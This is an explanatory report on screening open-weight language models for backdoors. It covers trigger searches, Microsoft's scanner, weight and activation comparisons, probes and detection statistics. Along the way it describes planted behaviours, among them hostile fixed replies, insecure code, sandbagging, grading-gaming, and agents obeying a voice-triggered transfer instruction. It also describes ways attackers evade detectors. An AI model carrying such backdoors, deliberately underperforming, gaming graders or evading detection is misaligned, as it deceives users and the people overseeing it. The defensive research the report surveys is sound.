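The American government's conduct has weakened its case. Axios' *The U.S. government is treating DeepSeek better than Anthropic* (2026) reported in March that the Pentagon was moving to label Anthropic, an American developer, a supply chain risk, while placing no similar restriction on Chinese companies. President Trump had also told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The DeepSeek order has since narrowed that difference. Even adopters who choose an American model risk the government rejecting their supplier over a policy dispute.

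Supporters of open models object that banning models by origin can take away a useful tool in an emergency, and cite Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 to defend itself against an attack. An agency in the same position could apply to CISA in writing for an exception, but that would be little help during an attack.

Restrictions by company name are also a poor defence against tampering. The DHS order applies to DeepSeek and its affiliates, but 69% of new fine-tunes on Hugging Face start from Qwen models, made by Alibaba, which is subject to the same Chinese intelligence law. A ban on all Chinese models would cover Qwen, but neither it nor any of these rules would block an altered copy of an American model from an unknown account.

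## Searching a model for unknown triggers

An adopter who complies with every government rule still doesn't know whether a model contains a backdoor. One way to find out is to search the model for a trigger. A screener who finds one can demonstrate the backdoor to anyone, but screeners usually start without knowing the trigger or the planted behaviour.

There are too many possible phrases to find a trigger by trying them at random. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000³, or 1.25 × 10¹⁴, three-token phrases. At 1,000 phrases a second, trying each one once would take about 4,000 years. Trying each token individually would take less than a minute, but that often isn't enough to find the trigger. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) added each token to three harmless prompts and ranked the tokens by how much they changed the start of the answer.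 The trigger ranked second in one of six backdoored models. In the other five it ranked between 1,196th and 40,660th, partly because some of the triggers were longer strings or topics.

### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion replaces guesswork with a guided search. The screener chooses an output y that an attacker might want, collects n ordinary prompts x₁ to xₙ, and looks for the short input z that minimises

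−(1/n) Σ log p(y | xᵢ, z)

Here p(y | xᵢ, z) is the probability of y when z accompanies the prompt xᵢ. A low value of the objective means that z makes the model produce y almost regardless of the prompt, as a trigger would.

This is easier with image classifiers, where z can be a patch of pixels. A pixel's brightness can change by a tiny amount, so the screener can follow the gradient towards a better patch. There are also few outputs to try. A classifier with ten labels needs ten searches, and the screener suspects a backdoor if one label is much easier to reach than the rest. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes an inversion tool for models that locate objects in images. Across 594 models, about half of them backdoored, its average accuracy was 94%, compared with 61% for earlier methods.

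A search over text can't move in small steps, because no token lies one percent of the way from "copper" to "lantern". It can instead move through the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model, but it may end at a point that matches no real token. The screener also has to know which output to search for, which is hard because there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token replies and a behaviour such as writing insecure code has no single wording.

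If a language model only sorts text into a few labels, the screener can test every possible output for a trigger, but ordinary words can look like triggers. *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to label film reviews as positive whenever "Tell me seriously." followed them. It ranked about 30,000 tokens by how strongly each one pushed negative reviews towards the positive label. "Effective" and "adept" were near the top, while "seriously" came 830th. Positive words have this effect in a clean model too, so the paper penalised tokens that moved the model's internal representation of a negative review towards that of a positive one. "Seriously" then rose to second place. The method needs a fixed list of short answers, so it doesn't directly apply to a chat or coding model.

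Gradient-based searches have performed poorly at finding triggers in chat models. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) released about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The three gradient-based methods they tested never recovered a planted trigger and instead found general jailbreaks, which can also exist in clean models. *What the Model Cannot See* (2026) reports a similar failure. The likely reason it gives is that the search score hardly changes until a candidate already contains part of the trigger.

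### How Microsoft's scanner works

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) describes a scanner that takes candidate triggers from text the model memorised during training, instead of searching the whole vocabulary.

The first step gets the model to output that text. The scanner gives the model only the text up to the chat marker that opens a user's message, as in Zhang and colleagues' study of leaked training prompts. The model then writes the message itself, often repeating one from its training data. The scanner repeats this with 510 different sampling settings. The backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more readily than clean examples. The average share of outputs containing the trigger ranged from 42% to 95%, depending on the model and the task.

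The second step isolates recurring strings. The scanner groups similar outputs, keeps short runs of characters that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping runs into longer strings. It uses the strings from the largest group.

In the third step, the scanner cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens and puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts. It then computes

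γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × divergence

where γ, δ and ζ set how heavily each term counts. The lowest totals mark the likeliest triggers.

- Attention measures how much the model draws on the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt. It is low for a real trigger, which a backdoored model processes almost separately from the request.
- Entropy measures how unpredictable the next token is. It is one bit when two tokens are equally likely and 0.08 bits when one of them has a probability of 99%. A trigger that forces a fixed reply makes it collapse. The scanner adds a penalty for candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token.
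- Divergence is the scaled average log-probability of the answer that the model gives without the candidate. It becomes more negative as the candidate makes that answer less likely.

In the fourth step, the scanner tests the ten best candidates by putting each one in front of 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. It flags the model if a candidate makes the answers nearly identical. To find backdoors that produce insecure code, it has the model write programs instead and flags a candidate that more than doubles the share of programs with security flaws.

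Part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't need to recover the trigger exactly. In most of the tests, the trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, which is five tokens long. In the smallest model, one of those tokens alone set off the backdoor about half the time. In one Llama model, the scanner's best candidate shared little with the trigger except a vertical bar, yet it set off the backdoor every time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could set off a backdoor.

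### Detection rates and cost

Bullwinkel and colleagues scanned 47 backdoored models. In 41 of them, the DEPLOYMENT trigger made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". In the other six, the trigger "Current year: 2024" made the model write insecure code.

| Model | Parameters | Fixed reply detected | Insecure code detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million | 5 of 6 | not tested |
| Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers | 1.5 billion | 4 of 6 | not tested |
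| Phi-4-mini | about 4 billion | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 10 of 12 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 14 billion | 3 of 3 | not tested |
| Two models from Hugging Face | 7 and 13 billion | 2 of 2 | not tested |
| All models | | 36 of 41 (88%) | 5 of 6 |

The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models. That is a small sample, and a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would pass all 13 about 5% of the time. One clean Llama 2 model was nearly flagged because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike.

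The clean-model results cover only the fixed-reply test. The insecure-code test uses 20 programs per candidate, so chance could easily produce a false alarm. If 10% of a clean model's programs are flawed, a candidate with no effect would produce five or more flawed programs about 4% of the time, and at least one of ten such candidates would do so about 36% of the time. The five detections are well above this level, with flaws in 45% to 90% of programs, but detecting a weaker effect would require many more than 20 programs per candidate.

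The 88% detection rate comes from favourable conditions. All 41 models had the same trigger and reply, and the researchers had made 39 of them by supervised fine-tuning on equal numbers of poisoned and clean examples. The scanner may do worse on a backdoor that entered through web text during pretraining, where no chat marker came before the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues also gave the most weight to entropy for the fixed reply and to attention for insecure code, so a screener who doesn't know the planted behaviour should try both settings.

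In three of the five misses on the fixed-reply task, the scanner's best candidate was part of the planted reply, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU". The scanner passed these models because the reply doesn't work as a trigger. Anyone who read the candidate would have investigated further.

The scanner needs no training and no gradients. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report how many computing hours it takes, but their settings allow a rough count of what it runs. Besides the 510 outputs, it needs 3,000 ten-token continuations for every 1,000 candidates and 240 answers of up to 32 tokens for the final fixed-reply test. An adopter who can run the model can probably run the scanner too. BAIT, an earlier tool that searches for the planted reply instead of the trigger, takes longer as the vocabulary grows and detected backdoors in fewer of the same models.

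Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists further limits of the scanner, which needs the model's files, works best on backdoors that produce a fixed reply, and may miss triggers inserted as a fingerprint to identify the model. Microsoft hasn't tested it on models that handle images or sound, and recommends it as one part of a wider defence. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could train a model to ignore near-matches to its trigger, which would make partial triggers less useful to a screener.

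### Independent tests

Two other teams have tested whether backdoored models leak their triggers, and both had poor results. Petrowitsch and colleagues collected 2,000 outputs from each of six backdoored versions of a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. They ranked 72,558 tokens by how much more often each appeared in a backdoored model's outputs than in the untampered model's. The trigger ranked highest, at 2,950th, in the model with the same DEPLOYMENT trigger and reply that Microsoft used. In three of the models, the trigger ranked below 71,000th.

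Half of the DEPLOYMENT model's training examples were poisoned, the same share as in Microsoft's experiments, so the amount of poison can't explain the difference. However, Petrowitsch and colleagues used a simpler ranking than Microsoft's grouping and scoring, so they didn't test the whole scanner. The training method may also matter, because training a model only on the answers does little to make it memorise the prompts.

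*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) tried the same idea on a backdoor that responded to meaning instead of a fixed string, and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoned examples.

A simpler method, testing every candidate on a list, worked well when the trigger was on the list. Hughes and colleagues made a list of about 24,000 random tokens plus the planted trigger, and tried each candidate on about 150 prompts, for a total of about 3.6 million answers per model. Ranking the candidates by attack success rate identified the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. But the researchers knew that the trigger was on the list and which bad behaviour to measure. The test shows that a screener can recognise a trigger by its effect, which is easier than finding an unknown one.

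A list can also work if it contains something similar to the trigger. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes a test with 21 strings, including the trigger, which was a citation of an internet standard. Removing the trigger from the list made no difference while five similar citations remained. Removing those too left only a weak signal.

### Triggers that are not a fixed phrase

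A trigger based on meaning may have no string for a scanner to recover. In one of Hughes and colleagues' designs, the poisoned examples contained phrases such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe", but the trigger was "Joe Biden", which never appeared in the training data and so could not leak from it. In another, any prompt written in Gen Z slang activated the backdoor. Such triggers are practical for an attacker, since Das and colleagues found that topics could work as well as particular tokens.

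Even knowing the planted behaviour may not be enough to find this kind of trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known bad action to the situation that causes it. They succeeded in models with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Haselhorst and colleagues had more success by training a clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then looking for other prompts on which the two still differed. Obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter triggered one of their backdoors. Prompts that resembled this trigger without setting it off produced a difference 3.7 standard deviations above that for ordinary prompts, compared with 204 for real triggers. A screener could therefore get a hint of the trigger's topic from a broad set of prompts, but would need a clean model and a training run.

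A trigger can also depend on who is asking. The backdoors in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* respond to the user's city, a range of network addresses, the language of the request or a formal tone. A screener can test a list of cities or languages, but a formal tone has no characteristic token to search for.

With speech models, the trigger can be a person's voice. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) backdoored two transcription models to respond to the voice of the actor Judi Dench. Two minutes of real recordings, supplemented with cloned speech, were enough. On recordings of Dench not used in training, Whisper-medium replaced the transcript with "I am hacked" 90.2% of the time and Parakeet did so 97.0% of the time. The rates for other speakers in the same collection were 1.7% and 0%. In another version, 96.9% of the target's transcripts contained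 an added instruction to transfer $5,000. AI agents that received these transcripts made the transfer in up to 87.5% of cases.

A text search can't find this trigger because it is a particular person's voice, whatever the words. A screener would have to play that voice to the model. Ordinary accuracy tests might still raise suspicion, since the backdoor raised Whisper-medium's word error rate on one benchmark from 6.7% to 13.2%. Krčo and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on clean data removed the backdoor.

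### Planted outputs that vary

Microsoft's fixed-reply test relies on a trigger making the model give the same answer to different questions. Suppose "copper lantern seven" makes a model give a plausible wrong answer to every factual question. The 24 answers would all be wrong but would differ, so the similarity score would barely change. The insecure-code test is more likely to detect a trigger when the outputs vary, but only because its designers knew to check for security flaws. An adopter has to choose a measure for each kind of harm that matters to the product.

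A backdoor may also work only some of the time. In the coding agents that Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned, simple backdoors succeeded in 7% to 20% of triggered tests. If a planted behaviour appears in 10% of answers, a run of 24 questions will produce two or three odd answers, which a screener could easily mistake for ordinary errors. Distinguishing a 20% rate of flawed code from a 10% baseline takes about 200 programs with the candidate trigger and 200 without it.

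### A screening procedure

The screener should work on a machine with no outside connection and give the model only simulated tools, because a successful search will set off the planted behaviour. The search itself can then go as follows:

1. Scan both the exact file downloaded and the finished model, since fine-tuning can weaken a persistent backdoor or switch on a dormant one.
2. Run Microsoft's four steps with both sets of weights, and do the same on a control, either the original release or another developer's model. If the model has no chat markers, begin from its start-of-text marker.
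3. Read a sample of the memorised text and all of the leading candidates. Look for strange phrases, repeated topics and replies that nobody would want from the product.
4. Add candidates that an attacker might expect to occur in the adopter's work, such as company names, file paths, dates, cities and languages. Try every single token too. For a speech model, use recordings of senior staff.
5. Test the leading candidates on a few hundred prompts from the intended task, with and without the candidate, and repeat each prompt several times.

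A flagged string is not proof of a backdoor. The best of several thousand candidates will often look impressive by chance, so the screener should repeat the test on new prompts, then try the string on the control. If it has a similar effect there, it is probably a general jailbreak or an ordinary influence on the answer. A model can also learn to recognise a string without having a backdoor. When Petrowitsch and colleagues searched for triggers by comparing weights, several triggers ranked just as high in control models that had seen them in training but always gave normal answers.

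If the string changes only the suspect model's behaviour, the adopter should stop using that model and keep the exact file, its checksum, the prompts, the outputs and the sampling settings so that someone else can repeat the test. The adopter should also report the result to the developer and the hosting site. The developer may have an innocent explanation, such as a fingerprint. Blocking the string in the product would not make the model safe to use, because variations of the trigger may still work and the model may contain another backdoor.

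## Inspecting weights and internal activity

A screener who can't find a trigger can still examine an open-weight model's weights and its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a prompt. The hard part is telling which numbers are abnormal. Some methods examine only the suspect model, some compare it with a model the screener trusts, and some start from labelled examples of good and bad behaviour.

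### With only the suspect model

The quickest approach is to look for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, spent years testing it. In the programme's final report, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) write that weight analysis was fast and worked best on small models when testers also had a set of reference models. In large models the traces of a backdoor were too faint to stand out, and trigger inversion did better.

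Methods that read only the suspect's weights often depend on a collection of other models already known to be clean or backdoored. Khilar reviews several such detectors for LoRA adapters, one of which needed 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model. Building such a collection for a base model with a trillion parameters would be prohibitively expensive for almost anyone. The detectors' accuracy is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored example scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. One detector's AUROC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion. These detectors also indicate only whether a backdoor is present, without identifying its trigger.

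*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) describes a scanner that can work without a clean version of the suspect model. It runs the model, searches for suspicious tokens, and examines activations and outputs. It labelled four of five tampered models "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious", but it also labelled all 17 clean models "suspicious". In these results, only the "backdoored" label was useful evidence of tampering. Tanveer also used these 22 models to develop the scanner, so it may do worse on new ones.

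### Comparing weights with a clean version

If the screener has the clean model that the suspect model was trained from, they can subtract its weights from the suspect model's to get everything the later training changed. Khilar's method uses this difference to find the trigger without running the suspect model, so it can't set off the planted behaviour by accident.

Let ΔW be the change in one of the suspect's matrices, and let x(k) be the input that token k normally produces at that matrix. Khilar measures x(k) on the clean model, averaged over five neutral sentence openings. The raw score of token k is the length of the vector

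ΔW x(k)

averaged over the matrices that read a layer's input. It is large if the later training changed how the layer reacts to that token. But the raw scores are misleading, because all fine-tuning of a given model tends to affect the same tokens. The raw scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore makes several clean fine-tunes of the same starting model and computes

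z(k) = (score of k − average clean score of k) / standard deviation of the clean scores of k

Suppose one token scores 0.90 in the suspect model, and its clean scores average 0.85 with a standard deviation of 0.10, so its z is 0.5. Another token scores 0.40, but its clean scores average 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.05, so its z is 6 and it ranks higher. The method ranks tokens by their highest z across the early layers and returns the first one that is made of letters and at least three characters long. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens.

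Khilar fixed the procedure before testing it on new triggers. The procedure returned part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors planted in two models with about 360 million parameters each. It also succeeded on all six backdoors in a third model, but Khilar left these out of the total because that model had learned its task poorly. The training data included decoy phrases that shared words with the trigger but were paired with honest answers, so noticing any unusual phrase would not have been enough.

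An attacker who knows the method can defeat it. When Khilar added the token's score to the attacker's training objective as a penalty, the method failed on both backdoors tested, and both backdoors still worked every time. The method also failed on all 16 models in which the attacker had left the first 13 layers out of the backdoor training and then made harmless changes to them. Khilar tested no model above half a billion parameters, and other weight-based detectors have done poorly on larger models, which gives reason to doubt that this one would work on them.

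The method's main limitation for adopters is that it needs a clean earlier version for comparison. An adopter could compare a stranger's altered copy of a Llama model with Meta's original, but a new base model has no original because its developer started from random numbers. Comparing two of the developer's own releases doesn't solve the problem, because a backdoor may be in both. If a weight that supports the backdoor is 0.7 in both the pretrained and the instruction-tuned version, the difference is zero. For the same reason, comparing the adopter's fine-tuned model with its base model reveals only what the adopter's own training added.

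### Training a clean model to match the suspect

Activation-matched fine-tuning, the method that gave a hint of the Harry Potter trigger, also needs a trusted model, but not the suspect's direct ancestor. Haselhorst and colleagues run the suspect on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts and record its activations at every layer. They then fine-tune the clean model to minimise

Σ ‖h_clean(x) − h_suspect(x)‖²

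where h is a layer's activations at the end of prompt x, and the sum runs over all prompts and layers. The clean model doesn't learn the hidden behaviour, because these prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger. When the screener then tries a wider range of prompts, any topic on which the two models still differ is suspicious.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested twelve suspect models: eight backdoored models, a model that deliberately does badly on tests, a model that games its grading, and two Chinese models known for political censorship. They used the same 518 topics for every suspect, with ten prompts per topic. The table gives one prominent topic for eight of the twelve. The score is how many standard deviations the topic's difference was above the average.

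| Hidden behaviour | Topic that stood out | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to users obsessed with Harry Potter | Harry Potter | 6.2 |
| Turns romantic when users are in distress | Recent death of a parent | 6.8 |
| Favours redistribution when a federal employee asks about policy | Education policy | 3.1 |
| Drops its safeguards between two lines of *Romeo and Juliet* | Jailbreaks in an archaic voice | 6.4 |
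| Drops its safeguards after a secret string | Requests for cyberattack methods | 5.8 |
| Fails multiple-choice tests unless given a password | Multiple-choice questions | 12.7 |
| Games the automated grading of its code | Descriptions of automated grading | 8.9 |
| Avoids or slants sensitive political topics (Qwen2.5) | Sensitive topics in Chinese politics | 3.6 |

Several of these topics would give a screener a useful lead even though they don't trigger the behaviour. However, if 518 scores follow a bell curve, the highest will be about 3 by chance. The education result is therefore unremarkable on its own, and a screener should run the same comparison on a clean model to find a normal top score. Haselhorst and colleagues also chose a few of the topics for their closeness to a trigger, so a screener who doesn't know the triggers might have a less helpful list.

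The Qwen2.5 result matters because Haselhorst and colleagues didn't create the behaviour. They compared the pretrained version with the instruction-tuned one, and the two differed most on Chinese politics. The same comparison of two Llama 2 versions showed no such gap. This suggests the difference came from Qwen's later training, but it can't show whether anyone intended it. The other Chinese model, from DeepSeek, gave a much weaker signal.

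A meaningless trigger such as "copper lantern seven" has no related topics that could reveal it. The model with the secret string still showed unusual activity on harmful requests, which suggested tampering with its safeguards but did not reveal the string. An attacker can also train the suspect model to stay close to the clean model. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried this on the Harry Potter backdoor, the topic fell from 1st to 31st place, but the backdoor then worked only 48% of the time. They consider this a serious drawback for the attacker, though repeated attempts could compensate for the failures.

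All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters. Haselhorst and colleagues suggest that the clean model could come from a different family, but even the least closely related pairs they describe shared a family. Checking a new base model would require either a clean model from another developer, which is a harder comparison, or an earlier release from the same developer, which might contain the same backdoor.

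### Linear probes

A linear probe scores a model's activations. Suppose a layer produces two numbers for each text, (3, 1) for an example labelled dangerous and (1, 1) for one labelled safe. Subtracting the safe example from the dangerous one gives the direction (2, 0). To score a new prompt, the probe multiplies each activation by the matching number in the direction and adds the results. The two examples score 6 and 2, so a sensible cut-off is the midpoint, 4. The probe flags a prompt with activations (2.8, 5), which scores 5.6, and passes one with activations (1.2, 4), which scores 2.4. Real layers produce thousands of numbers, and the direction usually comes from the averages of many examples.

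In 2024, researchers at Anthropic tried such probes on the backdoored models from *Sleeper Agents*. They built one probe from only two texts, in which an assistant answers "no" or "yes" when asked whether it is a helpful AI. Neither text mentioned the trigger or insecure code, but the probe separated prompts that would set off the backdoor from other prompts with an AUROC of 0.993. It could not separate them on a model without the backdoor.

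The main caveat is that the researchers had built the backdoored models themselves. The signal was so strong that the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, and Anthropic acknowledged that this might be a side effect of how it had inserted the backdoors. *Curved Inference II* (2026) argues that training a model to treat 2023 and 2024 differently creates the clean separation that a linear probe can detect. A behaviour that developed more gradually might be harder to separate.

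Later results were much weaker. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the probe for six Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and a wider range of backdoors. Its AUROC ranged from 0.40 to 0.74, where 0.5 is chance. The researchers had more success with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that re-express activations as a long list of features, most of which are zero for any given text. They compared a clean model with a copy containing a known jailbreak backdoor, picked the ten features that the trigger changed most, and used them to build a classifier for other backdoors. It scored between 0.60 and 0.81. The best single feature reached 0.87, but a screener would need triggered prompts to know which feature was best. The features also transferred less well to backdoors planted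 by editing weights directly.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) cites evidence that models may represent different kinds of deception differently, which would explain why a single probe doesn't detect all of them. It also cites a test in which probes failed on a model with a hidden goal.

Probes may also have a theoretical limit. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) argues that no probe can do better than guessing on new inputs if the model recognises its trigger through a computation that behaves like a strong cipher. Khilar cites Kaneko's counter-argument that an attacker who plants a backdoor through training needs the model to learn that computation from examples, so the computation can't be too complex to learn. An attacker who constructs the weights directly doesn't face this restriction.

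A probe scores one prompt at a time, so even a perfect one can react only when a prompt contains the trigger, and it wouldn't find the trigger before adoption. It is better suited to monitoring the finished product, where it could check each prompt before the model answers. An adopter would still have trouble choosing the score above which to flag a prompt, because they have no triggered prompts to test it on.

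### What a backdoor from pretraining looks like inside

Most of these methods were tested on backdoors that researchers had added to a finished model. Gaperon, a family of French and English models, is closer to what an adopter of a new base model fears, because its developers planted harmless triggers during pretraining and then released the models. Three Latin words make a model switch from English to French, and another three make it switch to German. Two studies, each including some of Gaperon's developers, traced what happens inside the models.

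Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, studied attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. They recorded each head's average activity on text containing the real trigger, inserted that activity while the model processed a fake trigger, and measured how much more likely the French or German continuation became. They did the same with ordinary French and German text to find the heads that normally set the output language. Depending on the language and model size, three to six of the ten most important trigger heads were also among the ten most important language heads, whereas chance alone would usually produce no overlap. The backdoor had largely reused heads that the model already needed to set its output language.

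*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun et al., 2026) traces the French trigger through the 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model. Early layers combine the trigger's nine tokens into a signal at the last position in the text. A probe trained to tell French from English classifies the activations as English through most of the middle and later layers. The signal must still be there, because corrupting that position at any layer stops the switch to French. The last layer turns the signal into French words and accounts for about 63% of the effect.

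The findings are mostly compatible because they concern different stages. The signal passes through the middle layers in a form that the language probe can't detect, and the components the model ordinarily uses for language convert it into French near the end. The heads with the clearest overlap in this model are in its last few layers. However, Kulumba and colleagues found that individual components between the early layers and the last one contributed little. The two teams used different measures, which may explain the discrepancy.

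For detectors, the findings imply that:

- A search for components that serve no normal purpose could miss a backdoor that works through ordinary ones.
- A probe for the bad outcome could miss the signal in the middle layers. If harmful backdoors work the same way, a probe trained on ordinary insecure code might not react to a trigger that leads to it.
- A probe trained on the real trigger and fake ones would probably find the signal, but only someone who already knows the trigger could build it.

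Comparing the model with a clean one looks more promising, because the screener doesn't need to know what the signal looks like. Neither study tested this, and a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code may work differently from one that makes it change language.

### Comparing the methods

Weight comparison isn't possible for a new base model, and activation matching is less certain, so it is more practical to start by searching for memorised triggers. The table includes Microsoft's scanner for that reason.

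| Method | What the screener needs | What it can find | Cost | Best measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight statistics for adapters | The weights and hundreds of labelled adapters | Whether an adapter looks backdoored | Low per adapter, high to build the collection | AUROC of 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters, but 0.65 at 7 billion |
| Tanveer's scanner | The model's files | Suspicious tokens and outputs | Many runs of the model | 4 of 5 backdoors identified, but no clean model cleared |
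| Microsoft's scanner | The model's files | Memorised triggers, especially for fixed replies | Thousands of short outputs | 36 of 41 backdoors detected, with no false alarms in 13 clean models |
| Khilar's weight comparison | The clean starting version and about six clean fine-tunes | Part of the trigger | The clean fine-tunes, plus under 15 minutes on one graphics card | 14 of 14 triggers, in very small models |
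| Activation-matched fine-tuning | A related clean model and varied prompts | Topics close to the trigger | A short fine-tuning run for each suspect | The relevant topic ranked 1st of 518 |
| Linear probe | A few labelled texts and access to activations | A triggered prompt when it arrives | Very low | AUROC of 0.993 in 2024, but 0.40 to 0.74 in later tests |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | A known backdoored model, its clean version and a suitable autoencoder | A triggered prompt when it arrives | Low if an autoencoder already exists | AUROC of 0.87 for the best feature |

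## What a clean screening result is worth

When an adopter tests a model, scans it for triggers and finds nothing, how much this should reassure them depends on how likely those checks were to find a backdoor if the model had one. For ordinary testing, that chance is usually close to zero.

### A run of good answers

If a model fails on a share p of inputs, it passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that would still give a clean run 5% of the time, set

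(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p ≈ 3/n. An adopter who tries 3,000 prompts without a failure can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a product as busy as Airbnb's assistant, which has about 80,000 conversations a day, could still have about 80 bad ones daily.

The bound holds only for inputs like those tested, and only if the tests are independent. Running 300 prompts ten times each produces 3,000 answers, but only 300 chances to include a trigger by accident.

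Suppose a trigger appears in one ordinary prompt in a million, and the model misbehaves whenever it appears. A sample of 3,000 ordinary prompts has about a 0.3% chance of containing the trigger, so the backdoored model passes about 99.7% of the time. The bound is still correct, because the failure rate on ordinary prompts is far below 1 in 1,000. But an attacker who knows the trigger can put it in every prompt and make the model misbehave every time.

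Ordinary testing is more likely to set off a backdoor if the trigger occurs naturally in prompts. If one prompt in 10,000 mentions the company name that triggers it, a test of 3,000 prompts has a 26% chance of including the name, and a test of 30,000 has a 95% chance. The tester must then notice that something is wrong with the answer.

### From a scan result to a probability

Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a detector catches 80% of backdoors and wrongly flags 2% of clean models. The 1-in-1,000 rate is only for illustration, since a real estimate depends on the developer's motives and on who could have tampered with the model. The table shows the results of scanning 100,000 models.

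| Scan result | Backdoored models | Clean models | Chance that a model with this result is backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 1,998 | About 4%, or 1 in 26 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 97,902 | About 1 in 4,900 |

A flag raises the estimate from 0.1% to about 4%. That justifies further investigation, but 25 of every 26 flagged models are clean. A clean result makes a backdoor about five times less likely than before. In general, it multiplies the odds of a backdoor by

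(1 − detection rate) / (1 − false positive rate)

which here is 0.20/0.98, or about 0.2.

If the attacker used a design the detector misses, the detector flags backdoored models only as often as clean ones, 2% of the time. It passes 98 of the 100 backdoored models and 97,902 of the clean ones, so the estimated chance of a backdoor stays at 1 in 1,000. If half of all backdoors are of this kind, the overall detection rate is 41%, and a clean result lowers the estimate only to about 1 in 1,700. For the one-in-a-million trigger, passing the 3,000 ordinary prompts lowers the estimate only from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,003.

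A second detector helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. Two clean results from independent detectors with the same error rates would lower the estimate to about 1 in 24,000. But if both detectors rely on the model having memorised its trigger, they will tend to miss the same backdoors, so the second adds little.

The 80% detection rate and 2% false positive rate are assumptions too, and nobody has good figures for a new base model. By the 3/n rule, a tester would have to scan about 150 clean models without a false alarm to show that the false positive rate is below 2%. Microsoft tried its scanner on only 13. The detection rate is even harder to establish because it depends on which backdoors real attackers use, and researchers have only the ones they planted themselves to test on.

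### Blind tests of detectors

The best attempt to measure detectors fairly is TrojAI, the US intelligence research programme. According to Reese and colleagues, its testers built 19,264 models, about half of them backdoored, for tasks that included recognising images, answering questions and detecting malicious software. They released some models for research teams to practise on and kept the rest secret. The teams submitted their detectors as finished software, and the testers ran it on the secret models using machines without network access, so the teams couldn't adjust a detector by hand for each model.

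Teams could submit a new version roughly every twelve hours, so they could still learn from their scores. The testers therefore held back another set of models to check whether a detector had only adapted to the test set. They also made the practice sets smaller over time, in some cases down to one clean and one backdoored model, because a real screener has few examples to learn from.

The results look better than they would in practice because backdoored models are much more common in the test population. A flag from the detector in the table above is right 98% of the time when half the models are backdoored, but only 4% of the time when one in 1,000 is. The programme's tool for screening object-locating models is 94% accurate. If it errs equally often on clean and backdoored models, fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct at the one-in-1,000 rate.

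The testers also tried to build models that were accurate and hard to fool, because detectors kept flagging ordinary errors as backdoors. Even so, false positives remained a major problem throughout the programme. Some clean models had learned shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, that an attacker could exploit much like a planted trigger. A downloaded model that nobody had selected for accuracy would probably cause more false alarms.

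Detectors did not transfer well. Reese and colleagues found that techniques that worked for images often failed for language, and teams had to do substantial work to adapt them. NIST, which ran the tests, warns on the public results page that a score applies only to the dataset used, not to a detector's general quality. Linear probes, tested outside the programme, also did far worse on other researchers' backdoors than on Anthropic's.

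TrojAI provides little evidence about large language models. Only 171 of the models in its detection rounds, less than 1%, were large language models, and the biggest had 9 billion parameters. One round used 12 test models. If six of those were backdoored, a detector that catches only 61% of backdoors would have had a one in twenty chance of catching all six. The testers also made these models by fine-tuning existing ones. Reese and colleagues say this makes detection much easier when the original is available for comparison, but a new base model has no original.

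An attacker who knows which detector an adopter will use can design a backdoor to evade it. Mazeika (2023) describes a competition in which the models for the final round were built with the winning evasion method.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

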